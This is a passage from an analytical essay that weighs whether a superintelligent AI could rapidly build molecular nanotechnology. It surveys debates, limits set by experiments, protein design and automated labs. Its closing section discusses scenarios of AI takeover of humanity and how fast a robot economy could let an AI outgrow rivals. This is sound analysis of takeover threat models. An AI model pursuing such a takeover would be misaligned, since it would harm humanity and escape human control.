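Kokotajlo replied on the day the investigation appeared that it missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could achieve atomically precise manufacturing in a few years. He conceded that ordinary human science would probably not achieve it within a lifetime. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at only 5 per cent, because there are so many other materials to try.

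In reply, titotal gave a self-copying diamondoid factory no more than a 10 per cent chance of being possible even in principle, since a single unworkable step would ruin it, but was more than 95 per cent confident that some replicator more impressive than bacteria could exist. The two therefore agreed more than it first seemed, and their remaining disagreement was about laboratories. titotal argued that AIs relying on human technicians would work at a human pace, and that building an automated laboratory would take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with a cooperative country at their disposal might build one in a year or two, and that people could do the lab work for them in the meantime. He admitted that his numbers were guesses and suspected that titotal's were too.

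Kokotajlo's cooperative country makes the research easier, but an AI that already controls a country has much less need of nanotechnology to gain power. Someone would probably tell the outside world about the project, as titotal pointed out. *Contra EY*, another reply to Yudkowsky, also objects that the AI would depend on people to do the research needed to produce its molecular machines.

In November 2023, Yudkowsky joined the discussion and wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. The change is reasonable if the question is whether any strong replicator is possible. But Drexler calculated his speeds and error rates for very stiff parts, and they don't automatically apply to other materials. The commenter Muireall had already noted that without such stiffness, each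 step succeeds only some of the time, and the machinery needs systems for repair and recycling. The result would be closer to a living cell than to Drexler's factory.

Ben Snodin, who has studied nanotechnology as a possible source of extreme risk, thought that because it is difficult, it would be one of the later technologies to arrive if AI sped up progress, though it might still come quickly in calendar time. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, he had earlier guessed at a 4 to 5 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance that it would come before transformative AI.

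Even the higher figure is hard to reconcile with Cotra's timetable. If the technology had an even chance of being feasible, transformative AI had a 30 per cent chance of arriving a few years before 2040, and AI then needed only a year or two to develop it, the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 would be about 15 per cent. Snodin called his numbers very rough and unstable, so the comparison shows only that someone who took AI seriously did not expect it to deliver assemblers at once.

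### How much testing can thought replace?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments impose some limit. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, and no vehicle can get it below an hour. The same sum applies to research:

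time = (thinking ÷ speed-up in thinking) + (testing ÷ speed-up in testing)

Suppose a project would take humans thirty years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about 13 hours, but the experiments would still take fifteen years. To finish the project in a year, the AI would have to speed up the experiments fifteenfold, and to finish in a month, about 180-fold.

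Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could spend less time waiting for experiments. It could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, run many crude tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It could also build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. Good researchers already do all of this, and an AI with decades of thinking time between experiments would surely do it better.

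However, running tests side by side does not help when each test depends on the result of the previous one, and both Drexler and Yudkowsky expect each generation of machinery to build the next. If there were five generations, each needing twenty week-long rounds of building and testing, the sequence would take nearly two years no matter how many laboratories worked on it. Later rounds might be much quicker, since small machines work fast, but the early ones would have to use equipment that people have already built.

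One of the examples in the supplement is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with improved methods. But finishing early saved 13 per cent of the planned fifteen years, and the researchers had needed the earlier years to develop those methods.

Simulation is the best hope of avoiding experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern chemical bonds, but can solve them exactly only for very small systems, so they use approximations. In the most common method, computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a calculation that takes a day for 200 atoms would take almost three years for 2,000. Models trained on such calculations are far faster, but inherit their errors.

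Small errors matter because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier:

rate ∝ e^(−barrier ÷ kT)

Errors of 0.1 electronvolts in the calculated barrier are common, and an error of that size changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold at room temperature and more than a millionfold at 77 kelvin. The two bonds that might have broken in the Ottawa experiments differed by less than 0.1 electronvolts. A better theorist could reduce such errors, and a superintelligence might reduce them a great deal, but for now an experimenter still has to try the reaction.

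### What protein design shows

People who expect AI to replace experiments can point to protein folding. Yudkowsky had long assumed that a superintelligent AI would begin by predicting how proteins fold, which some critics thought might be too hard even for such a system. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was nowhere near superintelligent, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

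But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. It shows how much an AI can learn from a lot of good data. The published data on mechanosynthesis consist of several hundred attempts at a few reactions, nearly all on silicon. Researchers would have to run many more experiments before an AI could learn mechanosynthesis the same way.

AI has since made it much easier to design new proteins. In 2025 the developers of BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target, reported that between 10 and 100 per cent of their designs worked, depending on the target. For a 90 per cent chance of finding a working design, a laboratory has to test about 2,300 designs if one in a thousand works, but only 22 if one in ten does.

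Each test still takes time. According to Works in Progress, a tabletop machine for making proteins adds one amino acid every two and a half minutes, so a chain of 300 takes about twelve and a half hours. A human ribosome makes the same chain in two and a half minutes. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do about fourteen years' worth of human thinking while the machine made one chain. It could order thousands of different proteins at once, but that would not make any of them faster to produce.

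Automated laboratories are good at this kind of parallel work. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost by 40 per cent. The gain came on a problem where robots can handle the liquids and a machine can measure the result.

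Robots have had more trouble when the result is hard to interpret. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements used to identify the samples.

Work on assemblers is more like the second case. The Ottawa researchers use clean silicon in a vacuum, close to absolute zero, and identify their products by looking at individual atoms. A robot that pipettes liquids cannot do this. In a passage titotal quotes, Moriarty suggests that machine learning could help by classifying images, repairing tips and positioning atoms. With that help, one instrument might run day and night without an operator, which could make this research several times faster, but running a hundred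 instruments would still require building them.

### What Drexler and Jones expect from AI

Drexler thinks the success of protein design matters a great deal for his old programme, which was to start with designing proteins. Progress on that step was disappointing for forty years, but in a March 2024 article he wrote that AI had removed the obstacle. He expects design to be the bottleneck again at later stages, and the speed of progress to depend on AI.

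He does not conclude that assemblers are close, and he describes the remaining chain of developments as long, running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He tells readers that they can mostly ignore the subject when thinking about AI, since advances in robotics, production and automated research lead to the same conclusions. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he writes. This is a surprising judgement from the man who made assemblers famous. He differs here from Yudkowsky, although they agree about what is physically possible.

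Jones is more doubtful that AI would help. In his 2026 Soft Machines post *The slow road to digital matter*, he notes that Kurzweil's singularity needs nanotechnology to connect superhuman intelligence to the physical world, and that many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to supply it. He thinks this might be plausible if politics had caused the delay, since an AI would not need a committee's approval to work on an unfashionable idea. But if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology, it isn't clear that more intelligence would make his machines work.

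This is right about Drexler's particular design, but an AI could use a different one. If stiff machinery fails, a capable AI would presumably try the soft kind that Jones favours, and AI is already good at designing proteins. That might produce remarkable medicines and materials, but the machines might also need water, tolerate errors and grow no faster than bacteria, which would make them much less useful for building chip factories.

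Jones offers only politics and biology as explanations, which also leaves out the one with the most support, that the work was harder than Drexler's followers expected. If so, how much AI would help depends on what makes the work hard. AI should help a great deal with designing thousands of parts that fit together, but much less with growing a clean diamond surface or keeping water out of a vacuum chamber.

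### A fast takeoff without assemblers

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could defeat humanity with a much smaller technological advantage than nanotechnology would provide. They write in the supplement that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and the takeover story in their book doesn't use it. Refuting the diamondoid bacteria scenario therefore removes one of the fastest routes to a takeover, and should make a takeover within days seem less likely, but it does not refute their main argument.

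Economic growth could also become very fast with ordinary machines. *The industrial explosion* divides the process into three stages and puts nanotechnology last. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots build and run the factories. The world's robot population last doubled in six years, but the paper tentatively estimates that abundant AI labour could cut the doubling time to about one year with today's physical technology. Some parts of the economy might grow faster. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

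A robot economy of this kind could eventually free an AI from depending on human labour, just as assemblers would. But it would need mines, factories and power lines, which are hard to hide, and it would give rivals far more time. If factories take a year to copy themselves, a thirty-day lead provides only about 6 per cent more factories.

The leader's initial share of world output would then matter much more. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its production every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in about twenty months. A company that started with a thousandth of world output would need more than ten years, and it would have to stop everyone else from copying its robots throughout.
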